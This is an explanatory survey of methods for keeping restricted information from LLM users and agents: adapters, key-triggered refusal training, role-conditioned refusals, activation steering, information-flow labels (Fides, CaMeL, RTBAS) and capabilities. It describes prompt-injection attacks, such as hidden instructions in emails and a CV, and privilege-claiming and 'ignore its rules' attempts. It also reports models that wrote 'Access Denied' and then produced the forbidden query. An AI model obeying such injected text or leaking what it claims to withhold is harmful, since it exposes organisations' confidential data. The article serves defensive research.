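Huang and Singh tried 64 attack scenarios, including users who posed as administrators, corrupted records, and batches that mixed permitted and forbidden requests. These produced 96 events in which the system should have denied access, and no private expert ran in any of them. Counters attached directly to the experts matched the routing logs.

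For comparison, they put a LoRA adapter with almost the same number of trainable weights behind a similar check. Across 200 benchmark requests with access denied, the adapter's modules still ran 1,225 times, or 0.04% as often as with access allowed. Those calls may have revealed nothing, and a better switch might have prevented them. But the proof by Jayaraman and colleagues assumes that inactive adapters contribute nothing. An operator who checked only the switch's setting would have missed the calls.

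The private experts made the model better at some tasks. On 100 tasks similar to the training examples, the share of exactly correct tool calls rose from 56% to 61%, a difference of five tasks. On 75 tasks from another benchmark, the share handled cleanly rose from 50.7% to 72.0%. On a sealed test of 160 tasks, which Huang and Singh opened only once, success was 15.0% without the private experts and 14.4% with them. The comparison adapter reached 70.7% on the 75 tasks, so the private experts' advantage is more in control than in quality.

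The sealed test also provides the clearest evidence of what happens when an operator removes part of a model. With access denied, the model's output was byte-for-byte identical to the original's. On the other two benchmarks, the output differed from the original's in 15 of 100 cases on one and 99 of 100 on the other, even though no private expert had run. Huang and Singh had run those requests in separate batches, which can introduce small numerical differences. A user who loses access therefore goes back to roughly the model that existed before the private part was added.

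Ana's adapter could work the same way. Her employer could block it from 1 April, and the assistant would plan her leave without it. The summary of her notes and the habit of keeping certain days free would remain, because neither is in the adapter.

Huang and Singh note that denying access doesn't show that the public part lacks the same ability. The original model may already have learned it, and the shared parts still run. For confidential information, the risk depends on the document. A model can't have read a memo written after its training ended, but it may well have read code that was once public. Huang and Singh also tested the method only on a skill, with one private tier, so their results don't show how well it would keep several departments' facts apart.

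### Where to divide the model

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rigid partitions are impractical because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general abilities without degrading the model. This is a strong objection to dividing up a model that has already learned from all its sources. It is weaker against adapters and private experts, which leave the general abilities in the original model and put only the new learning in separate parts. But some of that new learning is general too. An adapter trained on confidential contracts may learn how to draft a good contract, and users without clearance then get neither that skill nor the confidential terms.

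Access lists also change in ways that split a security domain. D1 and D2 began in one domain because A, B and C could read both. If C loses access to D1 alone, the two documents need different credentials, but a single adapter holds what the model learned from both. The organisation must take the whole adapter away from C or train new ones. Training an adapter takes far less compute than training a model. In the experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues, one pass through the data took between a few minutes and a couple of hours on eight high-end processors. Giving every document its own adapter would avoid the problem, but each adapter would have very little to learn from, and most users would need hundreds at once. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their designs don't scale well beyond a handful of domains or support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps.

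Some knowledge comes only from combining sources. Suppose a personnel file names the one engineer who maintains a product, and a finance file shows that the product is about to close. Together they suggest that the engineer's job is at risk, though this appears in neither file. Adapters trained separately on the two files cannot learn the connection during training. Union can, because it trains one adapter on both files, but that adapter must be removed if either permission ends. Retrieval may serve better here, since the system can fetch both files together for someone cleared to read them. Neither method helps an organisation that lets a manager read both files but wants to withhold the conclusion, because permission to read both also gives access to the combination.

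## Training the model to respect permissions

A company could instead train one model on everything and train it to answer each question according to the credentials sent with it. Such a model could in principle answer a manager's questions about the personnel file and the finance file but decline to connect the two, which a model built from separate parts can't do.

The more common argument is cost. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an organisation with a different model for each level of clearance has to train and maintain all of them. Filtering a general model's answers is cheaper, but if an answer mixes public and restricted material, the filter rejects it even when public information would have been enough. A model that takes the user's credentials into account can write an answer that uses only public information.

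Some rules also depend on circumstances that are awkward to build into separate parts. *LLMAC* (2026) describes fine-tuning Mistral 7B to apply such rules, using synthetic requests. One rule lets a person review a piece of homework only if its author has submitted it, the reviewer neither wrote it nor reviewed it before, fewer than three reviews exist and nobody has graded it. Ordinary software can check these conditions once someone has written them down. A trained model would be more useful for requests that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a question about next year's headcount whose answer would reveal a plan to close an office.

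### A secret key for restricted knowledge

Liu and colleagues divide a model's knowledge into public knowledge, which anyone may ask about, and privileged knowledge, which requires a key. The key is a string of ten random tokens. An authorised user puts it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the question.

The training data pairs a detailed answer with a refusal for each question. For a privileged question, the detailed answer is the preferred one if the key is present, and the refusal is preferred if it is absent. For a privileged question *x* with the key λ, training minimises

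−log σ( β log [*f*(*y*₁ | λ, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*₁ | λ, *x*)] − β log [*f*(*y*₂ | λ, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*₂ | λ, *x*)] ).

Here *y*₁ is the preferred answer and *y*₂ is the rejected one. *f* is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and *f*₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Attackers use the same mechanism, called a backdoor, to plant hidden triggers in models.

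Liu and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 and one of Llama 3. When the privileged knowledge was medical advice, the models answered every medical question that came with the key and fewer than 1% of those that came without it. The other test used invented biographies of 200 authors, 20 of whom were restricted. Llama 3 correctly decided whether to answer 94.75% of the time, but only 400 of the 4,400 test cases called for a refusal. The published precision and recall imply that it answered 43 of those 400 without the key. The smaller Llama 2 answered 69, and the larger one answered 5. With the key, answers were almost as close to the reference text as those of an ordinary fine-tuned model (0.976 against 0.983 for Llama 3).

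The models refused every privileged question when given wrong keys, which is hard to reconcile with the leaks that occurred with no key. Nobody is likely to guess ten random tokens, and a bigger danger is that someone who has the key shares it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that their design has one fixed key and only two access levels.

### Roles and database permissions

Companies usually need more than two levels of access. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned six open models to answer or refuse according to a role stated before each question. The roles came from two imaginary organisations with 20 positions each. On invented company data, Llama 3.1 8B made the right decision 85.3% of the time. It was only slightly less accurate on new questions (84.0%) than on reworded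 training questions (86.3%).

The model had much more trouble distinguishing colleagues with permission from those without it. It refused 95.0% of requests from roles that didn't exist in the organisation, but only 68.8% of those from real roles without the necessary permission. In a company, someone asking for a file they aren't allowed to see is far more likely to be a colleague than a stranger. When the experimenters garbled the role's name, the model refused 50.8% of requests. Results varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other five models also refused nonexistent roles much more often than real ones without permission.

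*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which software can determine the right decision exactly. A model receives a question, a database description and the asker's permissions, and must either write a database query or refuse. For example, if the asker's role can't see the salary column, the model should refuse a question about average salaries. The researchers added four roles to each database in two public collections, Spider and BIRD.

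They compared three methods: having one model decide whether to allow a request and write the query in a single step, having a second model check the query against the permissions, and fine-tuning the first model on examples from Spider. The refusal score below combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unauthorised requests that the system refused, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns show how often a permitted query returned the right result.

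| Mistral 7B | Refusal score, Spider | Refusal score, BIRD | Correct results, Spider | Correct results, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.60 | 0.55 | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Second model checks | 0.87 | 0.82 | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuned on Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 | 75.6% | 34.2% |

Fine-tuning worked best on the kind of database the model had trained on. On BIRD, whose databases and permissions are more complex, the fine-tuned model missed about a fifth of the requests it should have refused, and more than four in ten of its refusals blocked someone with permission. The second model, GPT-4o-mini, did better there, but it is a stronger model than Mistral. When Mistral checked its own queries on Spider, the score was 0.66 instead of 0.87.

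Long lists of permissions made every method worse. When GPT-4o-mini did both the writing and the checking, the score on BIRD fell from 0.90 for the shortest lists to 0.69 for the longest, which averaged about 22,700 characters. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query.

### Writing out the check first

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out the permission check before it answers. The system prompt contains the user's permission labels, and any retrieved passage has its own label. The model first writes which permission the question requires, then which the user has, and then whether the two match. If a user cleared for chemistry asks about biology, the model records a mismatch and refuses. The training examples repeat each question for a user with the right label, a user with a wrong one and a member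 of the public.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets, including exam questions, reading passages and commands to a phone. The models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests, whether the user had a wrong label or none. Accuracy for authorised users was somewhat lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama scored 67.8% on WMDP, the set of questions about weapons, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 62.9% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 69.5%.

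Most attempts to talk the models out of refusing also failed. Across nine conditions on WMDP, users with a wrong label got past the refusal at most 0.27% of the time. Qwen, the smallest model, did worst, failing to refuse up to 9.1% of requests from members of the public.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained SudoLM with the same labels. Their Llama version failed to refuse 78.6% of users with a wrong label, but only 9.3% of the public. This is weak evidence against SudoLM, because its designers built it for two access levels and the retraining had probably gone wrong. The retrained model gave authorised users the right answer only 24.4% of the time, about half as often as the original Llama.

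To test whether the written check affects the model's answer, Li and colleagues inserted false statements into it, such as a statement that an authorised user's permissions did not match. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The answer therefore depends on the check, as the design intends, but this could also help an attacker who managed to insert a false approval. The reported interventions only pushed the model towards refusing.

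### Shifting the model's activations

Two other methods change the model's activations rather than its weights. Both rely on the finding that the same question produces measurably different activations when the prompt states different permissions.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a version that needs no training. For each department, the software averages the activations from a small set of examples to get an "anchor". When someone asks a question, it measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that person's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software moves the activations *h* by

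α(*c*ₚ − *h*) − β Σⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *h*),

where *c*ₚ is the user's anchor and the sum covers the anchors of departments closed to that user. The experimenters used α = 0.6 and β = 0.02. Suppose that an activation is a single number, 5, the user's anchor is 2 and the only forbidden anchor is 8. The shift is 0.6 × (2 − 5) − 0.02 × (8 − 5) = −1.86, which moves the activation to 3.14, nearer the user's own department.

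The test ran three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on invented workplace questions for five departments. Restricted terms appeared in the output at a rate of 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the prompt merely stated the rules. Users who pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, down from about 30%. The rate of useful answers to permitted questions stayed about the same for two models but fell from 81% to 75% for Gemma. Counting restricted terms misses paraphrases, so the true rate of leaks may be higher.

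*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns the shifts from examples instead. It finds the few directions in which permissions change the activations, then trains a small adjustment within those directions for each permission level. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

The researchers tested PERMIT on records from a medical management system, with four job roles and four permission levels for each. The prompt contained the records, including fields that the user wasn't allowed to see. With no rules at all, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen both leaked restricted details in about 97% of cases. Stating the rules in the prompt cut this to 9.0% for Llama and 42.2% for Qwen, while PERMIT cut it to zero for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. With PERMIT, Llama provided permitted information about as well as it did with stated rules, and Qwen did so much better. When users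 told Llama to ignore its rules or claimed higher privileges, the leakage rate was 1.0% with PERMIT and 14.0% with stated rules.

These are good results, but software could simply have deleted the forbidden fields before the model read the records. PERMIT would be more valuable for free text, such as a doctor's letter, where permitted and forbidden details can appear in the same sentence.

### Relying on a refusal

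All these methods leave the restricted information within the model's reach and train or steer the model not to reveal it. An unusual wording, a long conversation or an instruction hidden in a document may then get the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, argues that fine-tuning can reduce such failures but that no known method eliminates them. She recommends treating even a well-trained model as only one layer of protection, and using deterministic controls wherever a rule is precise enough for software to enforce. The second recommendation clearly applies to access lists.

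Defenders of this training can reply that absolute guarantees sacrifice too much accuracy. Jayaraman and colleagues' separate adapters answered far fewer new questions correctly than a shared one did. Combining several safeguards may reduce the risk enough without that loss. If a model leaks on 10% of forbidden requests and a filter misses 10% of those leaks, information gets through on only 1% of the requests. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to recognise a hidden signal of who is asking, presents its method as an addition to other safeguards.

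That calculation assumes the two fail independently. Similar models may fail on the same requests, and Baracaldo warns against using a model to guard itself. Mistral did poorly at checking its own queries, which supports her warning. However, all these experiments used fairly small models, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may make fewer mistakes.

Layered defenses are most convincing when one layer doesn't depend on a model. In the tests by Klisura and colleagues, the salaries are in a database, which can reject a forbidden query whatever the model writes. Training is still useful there because it reduces wasted calls to the language model. Over 2,000 requests, an agent that checked permissions first made 2,734 calls, compared with 5,168 for one that kept retrying queries it had no permission to run.

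If the salaries are in the weights, no database can reject a request for them, and the company's only remaining firm control is over who may use the model. So the company would do better to keep facts with clear access lists out of the weights. Training the model to withhold information is better suited to rules that can't be written precisely in software, such as not letting a reader infer a closure from figures that look harmless.

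### Permissions that change after training

None of these experiments ended a permission after training and measured what the model did next. Almheiri and colleagues say they didn't address changes to roles, and Klisura and colleagues tested only fixed roles. Their results still give some idea of what would happen if a permission ended.

If a person loses access, the software can change the role or label in the prompt without retraining the model. Klisura and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.93 on combinations of database and role that weren't in its training data, so a model can apply new permissions. But someone who has moved out of the finance department still has a real role in the company, a case that Almheiri and colleagues' models handled less well. If SudoLM's users hold the key themselves, the operator can't take it back from one person without training the model to recognise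 a new key.

Changing the permission on the information itself is harder. Suppose a company trains a Chain-of-Authorization model while pay bands are open to all staff, then restricts them to the personnel department. The model has learned that questions about pay require the all-staff label, so it will probably keep accepting that label until someone retrains it. By contrast, a passage supplied in the prompt can carry its new label immediately.

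The methods differ in how they handle roles created after training. Li and colleagues add each label to the model's vocabulary as a new token, so a label created later would have no learned meaning. Almheiri and colleagues train their models to refuse unknown roles, which is safe but would deny a new department access until the next round of training. The anchor method could add a department from a few examples, while PERMIT would require training another small adjustment.

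Old approvals can also persist outside the weights. Baracaldo points out that ShieldAgent, a system that checks an agent's plans, retrieves past workflows marked as safe and uses them as examples. Some of these workflows may date from before a user lost access or left the company.

In Ana's case, the operator could change the assistant's label on 1 April, or put the end date in the prompt and rely on the model to compare it with the current date. None of these studies tested an end date. They also scored only what the models said or the queries the models wrote, so they would not detect a model that refused to state Ana's diagnosis in April but still kept the day after each appointment free of meetings.

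## Tracking data with labels outside the model

A model trained to respect permissions sometimes makes mistakes about what to withhold. Information flow control moves that decision to ordinary software, which labels each piece of data, works out the label of anything the system makes from it, and checks that label before the system sends a message or changes a file. A hidden instruction can't alter the labels, even if it misleads the model.

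Unlike a document's access control list, a label is supposed to stay with the information in whatever the system makes from it, such as a summary or a draft email.

### Combining labels

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in a lattice. Labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and any two have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Anything computed from two sources takes the join of their labels.

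A confidentiality label can simply be the set of people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the join of two such labels as the intersection of their readers. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Charlie may read a budget, that Bob, Charlie and Dana may read a contract, and that Alice, Charlie and Dana may read a pay review. A summary of the budget and the contract has the label

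{Alice, Bob, Charlie} ∩ {Bob, Charlie, Dana} = {Bob, Charlie}.

If the summary also draws on the pay review, the label becomes {Bob, Charlie} ∩ {Alice, Charlie, Dana} = {Charlie}, so only Charlie may read the summary, even though three people may read each of the three documents.

Labels can carry other limits too. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) gives an example that combines reliability with dates. Ana's medical notes could be labelled for one purpose, scheduling leave, until 31 March. If her calendar's label allows scheduling both leave and meetings until 31 December, a plan made from the two would keep only the shared purpose and the earlier date. The software would still need information about each action's purpose, which a request to create a calendar entry doesn't normally include.

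### Noninterference and its exceptions

The strictest goal for such a system is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that if two runs differ only in their secret data, a person without clearance sees exactly the same thing in both. This rules out indirect leaks as well as copies. Suppose an agent reads a confidential plan and posts a public guide to redundancy pay only if the plan is to close an office. The guide contains no secrets, but staff can guess the plan when it appears.

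Few useful systems can always meet that standard. A login screen has to reveal whether a password was right, and a company may want to publish average pay from confidential salaries. Declassification is a deliberate exception in which someone with authority gives data a less restrictive label. It is "robust" if an attacker can't influence the decision to release the data.

### How Fides works

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent system called Fides around these ideas. Each item has a confidentiality label and an integrity label, which marks the item as trusted or untrusted. The integrity label is meant to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted.

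The planner is the part of the software that runs the agent. At each turn it queries the model, calls a tool or answers the user. A basic planner adds everything the tools return to the conversation, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything in it. One email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the software may then have to block a payment that the user asked for.

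Fides avoids this by hiding values from the model. If a tool returns data whose label would make the conversation's label stricter, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward three emails to a colleague, for example, by passing the variable to the messaging tool without reading them. The emails keep their label, and the conversation's label doesn't change.

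Some tasks depend on what an email contains. The planner can reveal a variable to the model, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label. It can also question a separate, "quarantined" model that has no tools, and restrict the form of the answer. For example, it can ask whether any of the emails requests a meeting and accept only yes or no. Fides records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but reject free text.

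A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but 20 of them can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, which is enough to work out a salary below a million dollars to the nearest dollar. Joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, which doesn't show how many questions were asked. An operator who uses this exception for confidential data would therefore need to count the questions separately.

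Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the call and its details come from trusted data. A message can go out only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The engine applies these rules regardless of what the model writes.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent perform. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks. None succeeded against Fides with its checks on. With the checks off, 21 did, so hiding values isn't enough by itself. Security had a cost, which shows in the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

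| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, Fides's average task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policy let many tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent grew to 16 percentage points.

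The perfect security score depends on accurate labels. The experimenters marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, but a company wouldn't know in advance where attacks would come from. The tests also provide better evidence of how Fides handles attacks than of how it enforces access lists. Fides hid values only because of their integrity labels, and the experimenters inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone might have shared it more widely.

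Even with perfect labels, Fides enforces only explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy blocks direct flows of data but doesn't prevent an observer from inferring information from the agent's choice of actions, so Fides could allow the redundancy guide to appear. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in effect ban an agent from writing anywhere public once it had read something secret. That is a fair reason to accept the weaker property, but it doesn't cover the case where permissions are hardest to enforce, when information changes what a system does without appearing in its output.

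### CaMeL and Microsoft's prototypes

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) has the agent write its plan before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and returns values, such as an address. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and applies a policy before every call. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they label data rather than grant access. A malicious email might change the address, but it can't add a step to the program, and the policy can refuse to send anything to an address from that source.

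*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds CaMeL much more secure than filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, with a modest drop in completed tasks. Fides can choose each step after seeing the result of the last, while CaMeL's program has to provide for different outcomes in advance.

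CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before the policy blocks the final step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their version can also enforce duties that CaMeL can't naturally express, such as closing a ticket before the job ends. A duty to delete a summary before the job ends would be the same kind of rule.

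Some products now include experimental label tracking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Users must turn it on, and it doesn't yet cover every tool. GitHub's server for connecting agents to repositories can label material from private repositories as private and material from public ones as untrusted. If an agent has read both, the policy stops it from posting in public. Microsoft has also added label tracking to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

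One of the sample policies, for messages to a Teams channel, compares the channel's members with the permitted readers only when untrusted data is present. If the agent has read only trusted data, the policy allows any message. This is robust declassification, and it relies on the assumption that an agent with no attacker influencing it shares things on purpose. But Microsoft also warns that an agent can do by mistake anything it can do on request. Under this policy, an agent working from trusted files could post the pay review to the wrong channel without asking anyone.

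### Label creep

Labels can also become too strict to be useful. A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, so any word in the prompt may have affected any word in the answer. To be safe, software must give the answer the join of every label in the prompt. The answer then becomes part of the conversation, and later answers inherit its label. After an assistant has read files from six departments, its user may be the only person allowed to see anything it writes, even a list of public holidays. This buildup, called label creep, explains much of the basic agent's drop from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks once the checks were on.

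Siddiqui and colleagues reduce it by dropping the labels of documents that the answer didn't need. Suppose someone asks for the population of New York, and a search returns a trusted page and an untrusted one that both give it. The model first answers from both pages. The software then measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the trusted page alone. Let *U* be the negative of the answer's perplexity, so that a higher *U* means a more likely answer. The software accepts the smaller set of documents if

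*U*(all documents) − *U*(smaller set) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the operator chooses. It then runs the model again on the smaller set and returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

The second run protects the excluded documents. If the software wrongly excludes a confidential file as unimportant, the new answer may be worse, but the model can't copy from a file it no longer has. A small indirect leak remains, because the software used the confidential file to decide whether the smaller set was good enough. Someone who sees the less restrictive label can infer that the file made little difference.

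In a test on invented personal records, each question came with 14 documents and 16,384 possible labels. The method found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions. It was less reliable on news articles. Where a less restrictive label was possible, it found the right one 57% of the time with the smaller of two Llama 2 models and 39% with the larger. The number of extra model runs can grow exponentially with the number of documents, but it stays small when there are only a few distinct labels.

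*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects the passages relevant to the agent's next action in one step, using either another model or a small classifier based on attention scores, which estimate how strongly an output depends on each passage. The software joins the labels of the selected passages and blanks out anything with a stricter label than the joined one before the agent's model writes. If the resulting tool call would still break the policy, the system asks the user.

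In 629 AgentDojo attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, its loss in task completion compared with an undefended agent was less than 1% when a model chose the passages and 3% with the classifier. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively. RTBAS failed to track one attack because the text containing it was labeled as the user's own. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the guarantees are only as good as the labels and policies.

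They also wrote 37 test cases about private data, such as a card number needed to book a flight. Asking the user to approve every action produced needless requests in 11 cases, compared with three for RTBAS when a model chose the passages. But RTBAS also failed to ask in four cases where it should have. Because it had blanked out the private data, those errors could spoil a task but not expose the data. (The printed definitions of the two error rates are reversed, so these counts follow the paper's discussion.) The extra model calls roughly doubled the cost of a banking task, from 1.5 to 3.2 cents, and the time it took, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

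### Measuring how much information flows

Another approach is to measure how strongly each passage influences the output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, short for Geometric Information Flow, start from the fact that a model represents each token as a list of numbers. They consider adding a little random noise *U*, with variance τ, to the numbers for one passage. This shifts the probabilities of the next token, *Y*. The more someone could learn about the noise by observing *Y*, the more information flows from the passage to the output. The score, in bits, is

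GIF = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ),

where each λᵢ measures how strongly noise in one direction shifts the probabilities. (These λᵢ have nothing to do with the tolerance λ above.) If τ is 0.01 and a passage has one λᵢ of 100 and the rest are zero, it scores ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit. In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to recommend hiring the applicant at $200,000. The instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's actual hiring criteria.

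Štorek and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the true flow *I*(*U*; *Y*) is at most GIF plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof therefore covers only very small changes around one prompt. Changing "the office will close" to "the office will stay open" is a large change, so the proof gives no bound on its effect.

They tested how well the method's highest-scoring tokens distinguished runs in which an agent broke a policy from runs in which it didn't. With the top 50 tokens, the average AUC on AgentDojo's attacks was 0.91 for GIF and 0.84 for an attention method based on RTBAS. On a benchmark of privacy leaks during web browsing, the averages were 0.75 and 0.57. GIF also identified the relevant text better on average than GPT-5.5 did when asked directly, at about a ninth of the cost.

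GIF is thus weaker at detecting leaks of private data, the task that matters most for permissions, than at detecting attacks. It also lacks the protection of rerunning the model without the excluded documents, because the restricted text stays in the prompt. A threshold or another model determines whether the measured flow is acceptable. A low score is evidence that little information got through, but it does not guarantee this.

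### The label of a trained model

Fides assumes that its language model is public and trusted, so the model adds nothing to the label of an answer. That assumption fails for a model fine-tuned on restricted files, because its weights are computed partly from those files.

Let *R*(*d*) be the set of people who may read document *d*. A company starts with a public model and fine-tunes it on documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. Any document may have affected any weight, so the weights *W* take the join of all the documents' labels:

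*R*(*W*) = *R*(*d*₁) ∩ *R*(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*d*ₙ).

The model computes an answer *y* from its weights and a prompt *p*, so *R*(*y*) = *R*(*W*) ∩ *R*(*p*). A restricted prompt can shrink the set of readers, but no prompt can enlarge it. A person may therefore see an answer only if that person may read every training document. If the model was trained on the budget, the contract and the pay review, only Charlie may see its answers.

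Bhatt and colleagues reached the same full-clearance rule by assuming that a user might extract any training document. Here it follows solely from the fact that training combines all the documents. Because both arguments lead to the rule, it is harder to dismiss as excessive caution about one kind of attack. Under this rule, label creep becomes severe in training. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 99% chance of being allowed to read any given document. On average, about 366 of them could use a model trained on 100 documents. With 1,000 documents, the average falls to 0.04, so probably nobody could use the model. Real access lists follow teams and departments, which makes the decline less steep.

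With separate adapters, the answer takes only the labels of the prompt and the adapters the software switches on. The company could also declassify a model, perhaps because it was trained with differential privacy. Somebody would have to decide how much possible leakage is acceptable, because the lattice doesn't specify that.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Researchers can estimate how much a training document influenced an output, but an estimate isn't enough to justify dropping the document's label, as software might for a document in a prompt. Software could drop the pay review's label from an answer about holiday rules and show the answer to Bob only if the pay review were known not to have influenced it.

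Siddiqui and colleagues' method is safe even when its estimate is wrong, because the model runs again without the excluded documents. To do the same for training data, the company would have to retrain the model without the pay review and ask the question again. If the company only estimates that the pay review had little influence, the answer still comes from weights trained partly on the pay review.

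Repeated information also causes a problem. Suppose two confidential memos both state that an office will close, and either would be enough for the model to learn it. Removing either memo alone doesn't change the model's answer, so a method that tests documents one at a time would find that neither had any influence and drop both labels, even though the answer came entirely from them. Testing the memos together would catch this, but the number of possible groups doubles with each added document. GIF doesn't solve the problem either, because its proof covers small changes to a prompt, not the removal of documents from training.

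Siddiqui and colleagues compare their approach to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data for that level. Applied to training, the technique would be sound, because no restricted document could affect a model meant for people without clearance. But it would require a separate model for each security level, which Liu and colleagues designed SudoLM to avoid.

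## Granting agents narrow, revocable authority to act

Labels restrict where information can go after an agent has read it. An operator can also restrict what the agent can read or do, by giving it a separate permission for each thing a task requires and withdrawing that permission afterwards. A capability is an unforgeable token that carries such a permission by naming a resource and authorising its use.

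Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the idea to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn designed a system in which every running computation had its own list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it.

### The confused deputy

Access control lists work well until a program acts for two parties at once. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes such a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

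Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned this file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write to BILL, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

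Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Blocking output to other directories would have stopped legitimate work, since users had good reasons to write there and some had legitimate access to SYSX itself. Blocking only the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let programs state which of their two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

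With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a token for STAT, and the user would supply a token for the debugging file. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user without a token for BILL couldn't make the compiler write there just by naming the file.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain why capabilities differ from access control lists. Permissions can be shown in a table with a row for each program and a column for each file. An access control list is a column, stored with the file, and a list of capabilities is a row, held by the program. Both can record the same permissions at a given moment. But with access control lists, a file's name is separate from the permission to use it, so one party can supply the name while another supplies the permission. They call permissions that apply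 without the program selecting them "ambient authority".

### Taking a capability back

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be revoked, using a method that D. D. Redell described in 1974. They are answering a common objection that revocation is impossible because only the holder can remove a capability. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She keeps her own capability for the file and creates a forwarding proxy with two parts. She gives Bob the first part, which passes his requests on to the file, and keeps the second, which can break the connection. When she breaks it, Bob still has his part, but it no longer gives him access to the file. If he passed it to Ted, Ted loses access too.

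A proxy can also narrow a permission, which is called attenuation. It might forward requests to read the file but not to change it, or stop forwarding on a set date. Alice can add these limits without an administrator because she can place a proxy in front of anything she has access to.

### Access to a tool and permission for a call

An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy. It holds its user's permissions while reading emails and web pages written by strangers, any of which may contain text that tricks the agent into misusing those permissions.

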